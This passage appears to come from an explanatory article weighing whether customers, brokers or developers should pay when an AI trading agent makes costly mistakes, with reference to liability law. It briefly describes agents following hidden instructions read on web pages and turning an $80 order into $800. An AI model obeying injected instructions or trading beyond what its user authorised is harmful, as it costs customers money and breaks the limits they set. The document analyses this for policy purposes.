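The customer chose the agent, decided how much money to give it and wrote the instruction, and only the customer knows what they meant by it. If the customer keeps the gains, it seems fair that they bear the losses too. Customers can also easily prevent some mistakes by asking to approve each order or by putting $200 in the account instead of $2,000. American law has long accepted that software can make a contract on someone's behalf, and the appeals court in the Amazon case treated the agent's visit to the site as the user's, though the court wasn't deciding who pays for mistakes.

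This argument works well for losses from a bad investment, but not for those caused by a hidden instruction. A customer can't inspect a language model for weaknesses, and the provider may change it without telling anyone. Someone who clearly told the agent to buy $80 of ROAR did nothing that would explain an order for $800. Making that customer pay may teach people to use smaller accounts, but it gives the companies that could fix the agent little reason to do so.

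### Should the platform pay?

Brokers opened their accounts to agents because they expected more customers and more trading. They can set limits that an agent can't change, compare thousands of accounts, and spread the cost of rare mistakes over all of them. If Robinhood had to refund some losses from runaway agents, it would have a strong reason to add a daily loss limit or a cap on purchases.

A broker that had to refund every mistake an agent made couldn't tell which losses came from mistakes. Suppose 10,000 customers each ask an agent to make a trade that is equally likely to gain or lose $200. About 5,000 of them will lose money. If they all claim that the agent misunderstood them, and the broker refunds them, it pays about $1 million while the other customers keep their gains. The broker could demand each customer's chat with the agent before paying, but customers could edit their copies,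 and many would object to handing over the originals.

The platform's responsibility would be easier to defend if it covered only failures the platform could detect. A broker, for example, could pay when it accepts an order after the customer has cancelled the token, lets an agent exceed a limit, or carries out an obvious duplicate. It wouldn't pay for an $800 order that looked normal. This would give brokers a reason to improve the controls they have, without making them guess what customers wanted. However, a broker might offer fewer limits so that it had fewer failures to pay for. Regulators could prevent that by requiring a minimum set of limits.

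A bank that blocks agents has a better case for refusing to cover a customer's losses if it also offers a safe way for agents to do tasks such as paying a bill. National Law Review notes that an approved connection could strengthen the argument that it was unreasonable for the customer to share a password instead.

### Should the developer pay?

If an agent changes $80 to $800 or follows instructions it reads on a web page, the fault is in the agent, and its developer is usually the only party that can fix it for everyone. The developer can test the agent against hidden instructions before release and keep logs of what it read. When one company provides both the application and the model, it also has most of the evidence. Making that company pay for such failures would put the cost on the party that can fix them.

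Often, though, no single company built the agent. The customer may have written the application, taken the model from one company and the news feed from another, and told the agent to trade without approval. The model's developer may not have known that anyone would connect the model to a broker. An open model may come from a group with no money to pay claims. If developers were liable, they might forbid trading altogether, which would push customers towards software with no company to hold responsible. LexBlog compares the problem with the dispute over whether developers of cryptocurrency software are responsible for what people do with it, a dispute that produced years of litigation and no definitive answer.

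Product liability law offers limited help. The European Union's new directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A consumer can claim without proving that the developer was careless, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A purely financial loss, like the $72 on ROAR, isn't covered. The customer would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, and would first need to show that the agent was told to buy $80 of ROAR, not $800.
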